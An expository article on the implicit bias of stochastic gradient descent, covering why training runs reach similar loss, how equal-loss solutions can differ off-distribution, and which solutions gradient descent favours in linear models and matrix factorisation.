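# Implicit bias of stochastic gradient descent: which equal-loss solution training finds, and whether it matters for behaviour

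## Training, loss and reward

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, tends to end at some solutions rather than others even when the training objective rates them all equally. This tendency is called its implicit bias. Researchers began studying it to explain why training usually finds a solution that works well on new data, when a large network can fit its training data in a vast number of ways and many of them would work badly. The subject also has practical relevance because developers judge a model largely by its score on some objective, and that score is an incomplete guide to behaviour if models with the same score can behave differently.

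### Supervised training

A neural network turns an input into an output by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying a simple non-linear function. The adjustable numbers in this calculation are the network's weights, and a large network has billions of them. The symbol θ denotes the full list of weights.

In supervised training, the network gets examples that pair an input x with a correct answer y. For a classifier of photographs, x is the picture and y is a label such as "cow" or "no cow". The network outputs a probability p(y | x; θ) for each label, and a loss function converts that probability into a penalty. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one example is

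−log p(y | x; θ)

When a network puts probability 0.99 on the right label, its loss is about 0.01. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Language models are first trained with the same loss, where x is a stretch of text and y is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

The training loss is the average penalty over the training examples. The population loss is the average penalty over the whole distribution that the examples came from, such as all the photographs the same photographers might have taken. People care about the population loss, but *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that nobody can minimise it directly without complete knowledge of the distribution. Training therefore lowers the training loss instead, and developers estimate the population loss on held-out examples, which come from the same distribution but are not used in training.

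To lower the loss, one needs to know which way to move each weight. The gradient, written ∇, supplies this. It is a list with one number per weight, and each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Computing it over millions of examples for every step would cost too much, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it on a minibatch B, a small random handful of examples, and then takes a small step downhill:

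θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; B)

Here L(θ; B) is the average loss on the minibatch and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.40, its gradient entry is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step changes the weight to 0.38. A training run starts from random weights and repeats this step thousands or millions of times. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The final weights are called a solution.

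### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning deals with tasks that have no single correct answer to copy, only a way of scoring what the system did. In *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an agent follows a policy, a rule π(a | s; θ) that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. The agent receives numerical rewards for its actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. Training aims to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy might produce.

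The simplest method, REINFORCE, runs the policy for one episode and then updates the weights. Without the discount on later rewards, the update is

θ ← θ + η Σₖ Gₖ ∇log π(aₖ | sₖ; θ)

where Gₖ is the total reward from step k onwards. This is a policy-gradient update. The sign is now plus, because reward should go up. An action followed by a positive return becomes more probable and one followed by a negative return less so, and in practice the update usually subtracts a baseline from Gₖ, which makes the estimate less noisy. Unlike SGD on a fixed set of examples, the method learns from data that the policy itself generates.

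A language model is a policy in this sense, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the two kinds of training are now used in sequence. The model is first pretrained on text, then given supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers. Preference training follows, often with rewards from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

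Preference training commonly includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model that it started with. The penalty uses the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far a probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If P gives two answers probability 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.37. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this stage as a KL-regularised problem, in which training maximises the expected reward minus some multiple of the divergence from the starting model.

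If a checking program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final number and 0 for anything else, a model that solves the problem by algebra and one that solves it by trial and error are equal-reward policies, as is any mixture of the two. Reward therefore constrains less of a model's behaviour than cross-entropy does.

### Why many solutions have the same loss

The equation w₁ + w₂ = 1 has two unknowns and infinitely many solutions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use systems with more unknowns than equations as a model of deep learning. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data.

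*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) calculates the dimension of the set of solutions with zero training loss. It considers a network with n weights and d training examples, where n is larger than d and the loss is the squared difference between output and target. Zero loss means that the network matches every target, so each example gives one equation that the weights must satisfy. Each equation generally removes one dimension from the space of possible weights, so the zero-loss solutions, if any exist, form a smooth surface with n − d dimensions. A network with several outputs has one equation per output for each example. The theorem assumes a smooth activation function (the non-linear step inside each neuron) and may require an arbitrarily small change to the data.

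A small classifier with 1,000 input pixels, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and one output has 1,002,001 weights. If it is trained on 10,000 photographs, the surface of perfect solutions, if it exists, has 992,001 dimensions. Cooper's proof that such solutions exist requires the last hidden layer to have at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and few real networks are that wide. A sequel, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), states without proof that perfect solutions are expected to exist at much smaller widths.

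The theorem does not apply directly to large language models, because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero and these models often train on more tokens than they have weights. A weaker version does apply. Fixing the value of a smooth loss imposes only one equation on the n weights, which normally leaves n − 1 dimensions free, so there are many equal-loss solutions whether or not a perfect fit is possible.

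Some equal-loss solutions are the same function with different weights. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. Rescaling can do the same in networks that use ReLU, an activation that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 6x for any positive input x, and so does one with weights 4 and 1.5. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes less obvious redundancies that ReLU networks can also have. For example, a neuron that always outputs zero can do so with many different biases. The paper also reports a proof that, in networks with one hidden layer, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries, except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on along the same boundary.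 For deeper networks, the known results are partial. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that if a list of weights meets certain technical conditions, then any other list that computes the same function is a reordered and rescaled copy of it, apart from exceptional lists.

In the small classifier above, reordering hidden neurons produces separate copies of a solution and adds no dimensions, while rescaling them accounts for 1,000 dimensions, one per neuron. That leaves about 991,000. The subtraction is not rigorous, because Cooper's theorem and the result on symmetries assume different activation functions, but the remainder is far larger than 1,000. Nearly all the dimensions correspond to changes that keep the output fixed on the 10,000 training photographs and alter it on some other inputs.

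### The cow on the beach

Two solutions with equal training loss may differ on new photographs like those in the training set. In that case their population losses differ, and a held-out test will show it. Differences that such a test can't detect are harder to deal with.

Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and that no photograph without a cow has any grass in it. One classifier responds to the animal's shape and another to the grass. Both give the right label every time, with the same confidence, so their training losses are equal. Held-out photographs follow the same pattern, so the classifiers' population losses are equal too. Given a photograph of a cow on a beach, the first outputs "cow" and the second outputs "no cow". This photograph is an off-distribution input, meaning one of a kind that the training data did not contain.

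The example is based on a real study, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. The top five labels included "cow" for a cow in a pasture, but for a cow on a beach they were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The researchers then trained a classifier on images from automatic wildlife cameras. It got 19% of images wrong at the camera sites it had trained on and 41% wrong at new sites in the same region, with the same species. Cropping each image to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double. This is good evidence that classifiers depend on surroundings, but it does not show two equal-loss classifiers disagreeing, because each result compares how a single classifier performs in two settings.

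Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a case closer to the ideal one. Their images showed a star or a moon, and a network could classify both the training images and the ordinary test images by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position, because stars always appeared in one pair of corners and moons in the other. A plain fully connected network learned to use position, and it did no better than guessing when stars and moons appeared in other corners. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken that shortcut. So training may reach some rules more easily than others even when they fit the data equally well.

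A model can also learn a shortcut simply because it lowers the loss. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement that the lesion itself might not reveal, so the best-scoring classifier had to use it. Implicit bias isn't needed to explain that failure. In the cow example, relying on shape or on grass gives the same loss, so something other than the loss must determine which one the model uses.

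### Four senses of "the same solution"

Whether two training runs found "the same" solution depends on what one compares.

*Same weights* is the strictest sense, and two runs with different seeds practically never meet it. It matters for questions about the geometry of the loss, such as sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss at a solution), because the loss can curve differently around the two ReLU neurons above even though they compute the same function. This sense is too strict for questions about anything a user would notice.

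Two networks compute the *same function* if their outputs are identical on every possible input. This is the right sense of "same" for asking which solution training selects, because if two runs differ only in the order of their neurons, training has selected the same solution in both.

Two models make the *same predictions on the training distribution* if they agree on inputs like those in training, whether or not they agree on other inputs. The shape and grass classifiers are the same in this sense. This is the sense that matters for explaining why models have similar losses and how well a model does on an ordinary test.

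*Same behaviour on every input* concerns what the system does with its outputs. Two classifiers that give a cow 0.97 and 0.92 compute different functions but attach the same label. They behave alike if they attach the same label to every possible picture. If a language model samples its answers from its probabilities, the probabilities are its behaviour, so this sense becomes equivalent to "same function". Questions about safety and about use in unfamiliar conditions depend on this sense, and a held-out test cannot establish that two systems behave alike on every input. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the training objective by definition leaves performance on other distributions unspecified.

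Identical weights guarantee an identical function, and an identical function guarantees the other two kinds of agreement, but the reverse does not hold. Zhao and colleagues set out similar one-way implications for transformations of the weights. The same behaviour does not guarantee equal loss. The classifiers that give a cow probabilities of 0.97 and 0.92 attach the same label, but their losses are about 0.03 and 0.08. Equal loss guarantees none of the four kinds of agreement, because it is only an average. Two classifiers that each mislabel 100 photographs out of 10,000 may make the same 100 mistakes, or entirely different ones, in which case they disagree on 200. Low error limits how much they can disagree on familiar inputs, but not on unfamiliar ones, such as photographs taken on a beach.

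### Three questions

Separate training runs end at almost the same loss, and counting dimensions only partly explains why. It shows that many equal-loss solutions exist, but it doesn't show that SGD reaches them from a random start or explain why their population losses should also be equal.

Actual training is sensitive to more than held-out performance. The path that gradient steps take, the noise from minibatches, the starting weights and the parametrisation (the way weights combine to give the function) could each favour some solutions over others, even without a term in the loss that favours them. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a procedure sensitive only to held-out performance will return an arbitrary one of the solutions that perform equally well.

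Whether it matters for behaviour which equal-loss solution training finds depends on how the solutions differ. If they differ only in the order of their neurons, they behave identically, and the choice matters only for theory. But if one solution recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass behind them, the two may classify a cow on a beach differently. Policies with equal reward may behave differently even on the training task.

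## Why separate training runs reach similar loss

For a long time, researchers expected separate training runs to end at very different losses. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so it can have local minima, points where every small change to the weights raises the loss even though lower losses exist elsewhere. Gradient descent moves in small downhill steps and cannot easily leave a bad local minimum, so separate runs could get stuck at different losses.

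The worry had some support. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) cites a 1992 proof that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method works in every case. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) reports that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s did train unreliably, which helped turn the field towards simpler methods with convex losses. But people who later trained larger networks noticed that repeated runs gave very similar results.

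### Saddle points

The gradient is zero at local minima and also at saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued that in large networks almost all high-loss points with zero gradient are saddles. At a minimum, the loss must curve up in every direction. If each of 100 directions independently had a 50% chance of curving up, the probability that all of them did would be about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

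The directions in a real loss are not independent, so Dauphin and colleagues relied on a calculation by the physicists Bray and Dean for random functions of many variables. In such functions, the higher the value at a zero-gradient point, the larger the share of directions that lead down from it, and exceptions become exponentially rare as the number of variables grows. Any local minimum is therefore likely to have a value close to that of the global minimum.

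Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the pattern also holds for neural networks, whose loss is not a random function. They trained a small network on shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), and collected zero-gradient points with Newton's method, which converges to saddles as readily as to minima. Points with higher loss did have a larger share of directions in which the loss curved downward, though the curvatures did not follow the predicted distribution exactly. The result also suggests another explanation for the early failures. The loss is nearly flat around many saddles, and gradient descent crosses these plateaus so slowly that a run can look stuck in a local minimum when it isn't.

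### The spin-glass model

Choromanska and colleagues looked for a theoretical reason why a network's loss should resemble a random function. They wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the way, provided that every neuron on the path is switched on. After several simplifications, the loss takes the form of the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions. For a network with three layers of weights, it is, up to constants,

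L(w) = (1/Λ) Σᵢⱼₖ Xᵢⱼₖ wᵢ wⱼ wₖ

where Λ grows with the size of the network, the X's are independent random numbers, and the sum of the squared weights is fixed. Mathematicians had already worked out where the minima of this function lie. When Λ is large, they are in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and the number outside the band falls exponentially with Λ. Above the band, practically every zero-gradient point is a saddle with many ways down. If real losses had this shape, every run would descend to the band and end at about the same loss.

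The model's simplifications are severe. It treats the inputs to different paths as independent, although in a real network a huge number of paths start from the same pixel. It also treats each path as switched on or off regardless of the input, although the input determines whether a ReLU neuron is on. Kawaguchi points out that the labels have disappeared from the final formula, so the model gives the same loss whatever they are. It's hard to see how such a formula could explain how well a network fits them. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) later extended the calculation beyond ReLU in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, but they too call the original assumptions very strong.

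The experiments in the same paper are more convincing than the theory. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, on scaled-down MNIST digits. Test loss varied widely among the small networks, and some did poorly. The spread narrowed as the networks grew, even after adjusting for the larger networks' lower average loss. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell, from 0.76 at 25 neurons to 0.41 at 500, so in large networks the remaining differences in training loss predicted performance on new data less well.

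### What theorems establish

Stronger results exist for simpler networks. A deep linear network has several layers but no activation function, so it computes only linear functions, yet its loss is still not convex. The smallest example multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the input and target are both 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The only other point with zero gradient is w₁ = w₂ = 0. It is a saddle, because the loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases by the same amount.

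Kawaguchi proved that in linear networks of any depth and width trained with squared loss, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other zero-gradient point is a saddle, given mild conditions on the data. Depth makes some saddles harder to leave. With three weights in a row, the loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² has no curvature when all three are zero, so a run that starts nearby may take a long time to get away. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result about minima to any convex, differentiable loss, if the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input or all at least as wide as the output. Kawaguchi extends his result to ReLU networks only by keeping two of the spin-glass assumptions, including the one that paths switch on independently of the input.

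For activation functions used in practice, the main proofs concern very wide networks. When a layer has many neurons, tiny changes to each one add up to a large change in the output, so the network can fit its data while every neuron's weights stay near their starting values. Over such short distances, the output changes almost in proportion to the change in the weights, and the squared loss behaves much like a convex function. Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, used this to prove that gradient descent from a random start reaches zero training loss in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, if the layer is wide enough and no two training inputs are parallel. The loss shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step.

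*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a similar proof for deep networks and lists its limits. It analyses full gradient descent and leaves minibatches for later work. The proof requires each layer's width to be much larger than the number of training examples, whereas in realistic networks only the total number of weights is that large. It also doesn't cover test loss. The argument explains why very wide networks can all reach zero training loss, but their population losses could still differ.

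### Copies of the same solution

Some of the many minima are reordered copies of each other. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! orderings, or about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷. If the neurons all differ, each ordering gives a different list of weights with exactly the same loss. A second layer of 100 neurons raises the count to about 8.7 × 10³¹⁵. In ReLU networks, rescaling turns every one of these points into a surface with 100 dimensions per layer. (Such rescaling can alter sharpness too, which complicates claims about flat solutions.)

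These numbers explain why there are so many minima, but not why runs avoid bad ones, because a bad minimum whose neurons all differ has just as many copies as a good one. Symmetry matters more when comparing the weights of two solutions.

### Paths between solutions

Two groups found in 2018 that the valleys in the loss surface where different solutions lie are joined, which makes their equal depth less surprising. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained two networks from different random starts and then trained a path between them. The path was a smooth curve with a trained network fixed at each end and a third list of weights that determined how it bent. At each step they picked a random point on the curve, computed the loss of the network with the weights at that point, and adjusted the third list to lower that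 loss.

The table gives the training losses that Garipov and colleagues measured on standard image classifiers. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Network and data | Loss at the ends | Highest loss on the straight line | Highest loss on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 4.94 | 0.14 |
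| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.10 |

A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so the worst point on each straight line is worse than uniform guessing. The curve avoids nearly all of that rise. The pattern was similar but less clean for a small language model, whose test perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was about 79 at the ends and rose to 616 on the straight line and 84 on the curve.

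Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same conclusion with a method from chemistry that pulls a chain of points down into the low-loss region. Between ResNet-20 solutions on CIFAR-10, training loss rose from an average of 0.016 at the ends of the chain to 0.032 at its highest point, and test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The paper's title is slightly overstated for the harder cases. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, training loss rose sevenfold, from 0.043 to 0.298, though test error rose by only about two percentage points.

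Draxler and colleagues also explain why spare neurons should open such paths. If two neurons, A and B, have to swap places, changing both gradually would spoil the output halfway. But if the layer has a third neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, that neuron can first take on B's incoming weights without affecting the loss. The outgoing weights can then shift gradually from B to the copy, which leaves B idle and free to become a copy of A. The rest of the swap works the same way, and the loss never rises. This fits their finding that barriers shrink as networks get wider and deeper. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many independently trained networks.

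So the solutions that SGD reaches seem to lie in one connected region of low loss, at least in these image classifiers. The experiments can't rule out bad minima elsewhere, because every path connected two solutions that SGD had already found.

A straight path between solutions is a more demanding test. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained two copies of one network with different data orders and different random distortions of the images, then measured the error on the straight line between the results. When they made the copies at the start of training, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one for MNIST. This rise disappeared when they made the copies later, after 3% of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet. From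 then on, the randomness of SGD no longer affected which linearly connected region a run ended in.

Networks with different starting weights have high barriers between them, but part of the barrier may come only from the order of the neurons. Entezari and colleagues (2022) and Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) tested this by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before measuring the barrier between them. Summarising this work in *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) write that independently trained networks can be linearly connected after such matching. They add that matching by weights, one of the simpler methods, lowers the barrier only to some degree.

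### When runs do get stuck

Gradient descent can end in a bad local minimum. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) had one network learn to imitate another with k hidden neurons, so a student of the same size could in principle reach zero loss. They gave a computer-assisted proof that bad local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. They then ran gradient descent 1,000 times at each size. The share of runs that ended in a bad minimum was 0.3% with 6 neurons, 34.6% with 10, and 94% with 20.

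Unlike in the earlier experiments, a larger network did worse here, because the task grew along with the student and left it no spare neurons. One extra neuron cut the failure rate from 93.4% to 49.1% when the target had 19 neurons, and from 34.6% to 0.1% when it had 10. Safran and Shamir found no bad minima at any size they tried when the student had two or more extra neurons. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves part of this result by showing that adding one or two neurons turns several known families of bad minima into saddles. Separate runs therefore seem to need spare capacity to reach similarly low loss, and networks without it can fail even on a task they can represent perfectly.

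Separate runs can also reach similar loss without reaching the lowest loss available. Frankle and colleagues removed about 83% of the weights of ResNet-20 and retrained the rest from their original starting values. Accuracy fell 3.2 percentage points short of the full network's, yet it varied between seeds by less than 0.2 points. Equally sparse networks could match the full one when retrained from weights saved early in training. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also reduced the full network's accuracy, from 91.7% to 88.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points at each rate. Changing the seed made far less difference than changing the settings, so the claim that separate runs reach similar loss applies to runs with the same settings.

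### How much the loss varies in language models

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much a language model's loss varies between seeds. It trained a model with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens, five times for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. A difference of 0.008 in loss changes perplexity by about 0.8%. The two sources together produced barely more variation than either alone, which suggests that a small disturbance is enough to produce nearly the full spread.

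*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found gaps of a similar size in a model with 124 million weights. Two runs differed in smoothed training loss by an average of 0.011 when they had different starting weights and 0.016 when they had different data orders. These are averages over training, so they aren't strictly comparable with differences in final loss.

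The spread isn't always that small. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), the standard deviation of perplexity between seeds was 2.25 for a model with 79 million weights. One of its runs had a perplexity of 39.5, so the spread is about 6%, or 0.06 in loss. Repeating that run with the same seed changed the perplexity by only 0.04, so the seed caused most of the variation. But the standard deviation was calculated from three seeds, which are too few for a good estimate. All these models are also much smaller than the leading ones, and training a leading model several times to measure its spread would be extremely expensive.

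### Similar loss, different functions

Runs that reach similar losses can still start moving towards different solutions very early in training. Kwok and colleagues made two copies of a ResNet-20, changed one of them slightly, and trained both on CIFAR-10 with the same data order and other random choices. Changing a single weight at the start produced a high loss barrier between the final networks. A change of the same size had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training more stable, but did not remove the early sensitivity. Pretrained networks were generally far more stable during fine-tuning, although longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable for some language models.

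Reordering the neurons did not lower the barrier between the two ResNet-20s. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned different functions, but concede that a better matching method might have found a connection. The networks' internal representations differed more when the barrier was higher, which supports their interpretation. A barrier alone would be weak evidence, because it describes the weights halfway between two networks rather than the outputs of either one.

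Predictions give more direct evidence that the solutions are different functions. Draxler and colleagues found that the sets of test images misclassified by any two of their ResNet or DenseNet solutions overlapped by at most 70%. A typical ResNet-20 misclassifies about 850 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so two with nearly the same error rate must differ on at least a few hundred images. Garipov and colleagues found differences even along a single low-loss curve. Averaging the predictions of the networks at one end and about halfway along reduced errors as much as averaging those of two independently trained networks, which couldn't happen if the curve contained only rescaled copies of one function.

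Language models with similar loss can differ in what they are able to do. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable across seeds, but accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Some of that variation may be luck on questions that models of this size can barely answer, but models with different scores on the same questions must still have answered some of them differently.

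## Which solution gradient descent selects

Gradient descent favours some equal-loss solutions over others, and in simple problems researchers can calculate exactly which one it will reach. The clearest results are for full gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise because it computes the gradient on all the training examples at every step.

### The smallest fit

A linear model predicts w·x, the sum of the input's numbers multiplied by their weights. Suppose it has more weights than training examples, and that some choices of weights fit every example exactly. With the squared loss ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², each step of gradient descent is

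w ← w − η Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The bracket is a single number, the error on example i, so every step adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. A run that starts at zero therefore always has weights that are a combination of the training inputs. Let w* be the fit that such a run reaches. Any other perfect fit can be written as w* + z, and because the two fits agree on the training examples, z·xᵢ = 0 for every i. So z is perpendicular to every training input and hence to w*, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

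‖w* + z‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖z‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Every other fit is longer, so gradient descent from zero finds the smallest one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives this proof and notes that it assumes the run converges to a fit. For this loss it does, if the steps are small enough.

The smallest interesting case has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The perfect fits form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. From (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), halving the remaining error at each step and converging to (1, 2). From (3, 0) it also moves only along the direction (1, 2), and it converges to (3.4, 0.8).

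Both solutions have zero training loss. On the new input (2, −1), the solution (1, 2) predicts 0 and the solution (3.4, 0.8) predicts 6. The new input is perpendicular to the training input, so no training step changes the prediction on it. The model that started at (3, 0) predicted 6 before training and still does afterwards. In general, gradient descent on this loss ends at the fit nearest to its starting point, and the initial weights alone determine the predictions on inputs perpendicular to all the training inputs.

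Gradient descent from zero selects the same solution as adding a vanishingly small penalty on the length of w to the loss. Such a penalty, added to favour some solutions over others, is called a regulariser. If one minimises the squared loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², the solution in this example is (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ), which approaches (1, 2) as λ shrinks to zero.

The smallest fit can be wrong. If the first input is irrelevant and the true rule is 2.5 times the second, the correct answer for (2, −1) is −2.5, but the smallest fit predicts a different value.

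### Changing the parametrisation

Which fit is smallest depends on how we write the problem down. Suppose we record the first input in units ten times smaller, so the training input becomes (10, 2). The data contain the same information and the model can represent the same functions. But the smallest fit, converted back to the old units, is now about (4.81, 0.10), and it predicts 9.5 for the new input instead of 0.

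A less obvious change is to write each weight as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and run gradient descent on the u's and v's. Every number is a difference of two squares, so the model can still represent exactly the same functions. Let every u and v start at the same value α, which makes every w start at zero. With very small steps, each weight then changes at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = −4 (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) ∂L/∂wᵢ

The factor uᵢ² + vᵢ² works like a separate learning rate for each weight, and it rises as the weight grows. When α is tiny, both weights in the example grow exponentially from almost nothing. The second has twice the exponent, because its input is 2 instead of 1, and it has almost fitted the example by itself before the first has moved noticeably. The exact solution is

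w₁ = 2α² sinh(4s), w₂ = 2α² sinh(8s)

where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 and s increases from zero until w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The table gives the result for four starting sizes.

| Starting size α | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | −2.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 | −2.46 |

As α approaches zero, the solution approaches (0, 2.5), which predicts −2.5. This fit is sparse, meaning that some of its weights are zero. It is also the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, 2.5 compared with 3 for (1, 2). Zhao derives the same preference for non-negative weights written as squares. If every weight starts at β, the run ends at the fit that minimises

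Σ wᵢ log wᵢ + (log(1/β) − 1) Σ wᵢ

The second term favours sparse fits and dominates as β approaches zero. But its coefficient grows only with the logarithm of 1/β and is just 8.2 even at β = 0.0001, so the bias towards sparsity becomes exact only for extremely small initialisations.

All four runs in the table have the same data, loss, optimiser and initial function, and differ only in the size of the starting weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed how the solution changes with this size in a family of simple deep linear networks. When the starting weights are large, the model is in the "kernel" regime, where it behaves like a linear model with fixed features and gradient descent finds a smallest-norm fit. The proofs about very wide networks, whose weights hardly move during training, rely on the same regime.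 When the starting weights are small, the model is in the "rich" regime, where gradient descent can favour quite different solutions, such as sparse ones. Woodworth and colleagues also observed the transition between the two regimes in experiments with matrix factorisation and non-linear networks.

### Low rank in matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation is the next step towards a real network. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a table, such as the ratings viewers would give to films they haven't seen. Training the entries directly from zero leaves the missing ones at zero, because the loss doesn't depend on them. If the table is instead written as a product of two matrices and those are trained, each observed entry affects the missing ones. This product is a deep linear network with two layers.

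Training the factors from very small starting weights tends to give a table of low rank. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows, which equals the number of non-zero singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. For example, a 2 × 2 table might have 1 and 2 in the top row, 2 in the bottom left and the last entry missing. Filling in 4 would make the bottom row twice the top row and give the table rank 1, and gradient descent on the factors approaches 4 as the starting weights shrink. The mechanism resembles the one behind sparse fits. Large singular values grow faster than small ones, so a single one can fit the data before the others have grown.

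Sparse fits minimise a sum of absolute values, so researchers looked for a similar quantity here. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent started near zero finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. A norm is a measure of size that doubles when every entry doubles, is zero only for the zero matrix and obeys the triangle inequality.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case that rules out every norm at once. The observed entries of a 2 × 2 table require it to have the form

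W = [ x 1 ; 1 0 ]

with only x missing. Setting x = 0 gives the smallest nuclear norm and also the smallest sum of squares. But the determinant of W, which is W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂W₂₁, cannot change sign during training when the steps and the starting weights are tiny and the factors start out balanced. If it starts out positive, then W₁₁W₂₂ must stay above W₁₂W₂₁. As the loss falls, W₁₂W₂₁ approaches 1 and W₂₂ approaches 0, so W₁₁ has to grow without limit. Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity.

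Meanwhile the matrix gets closer to rank 1. At x = 0 both singular values are 1, and at x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) proves that this happens with probability at least 0.5 for factorisations of depth two or more with random symmetric starting weights. The same observations are also a counterexample for quasi-norms, which satisfy a weaker form of the triangle inequality.

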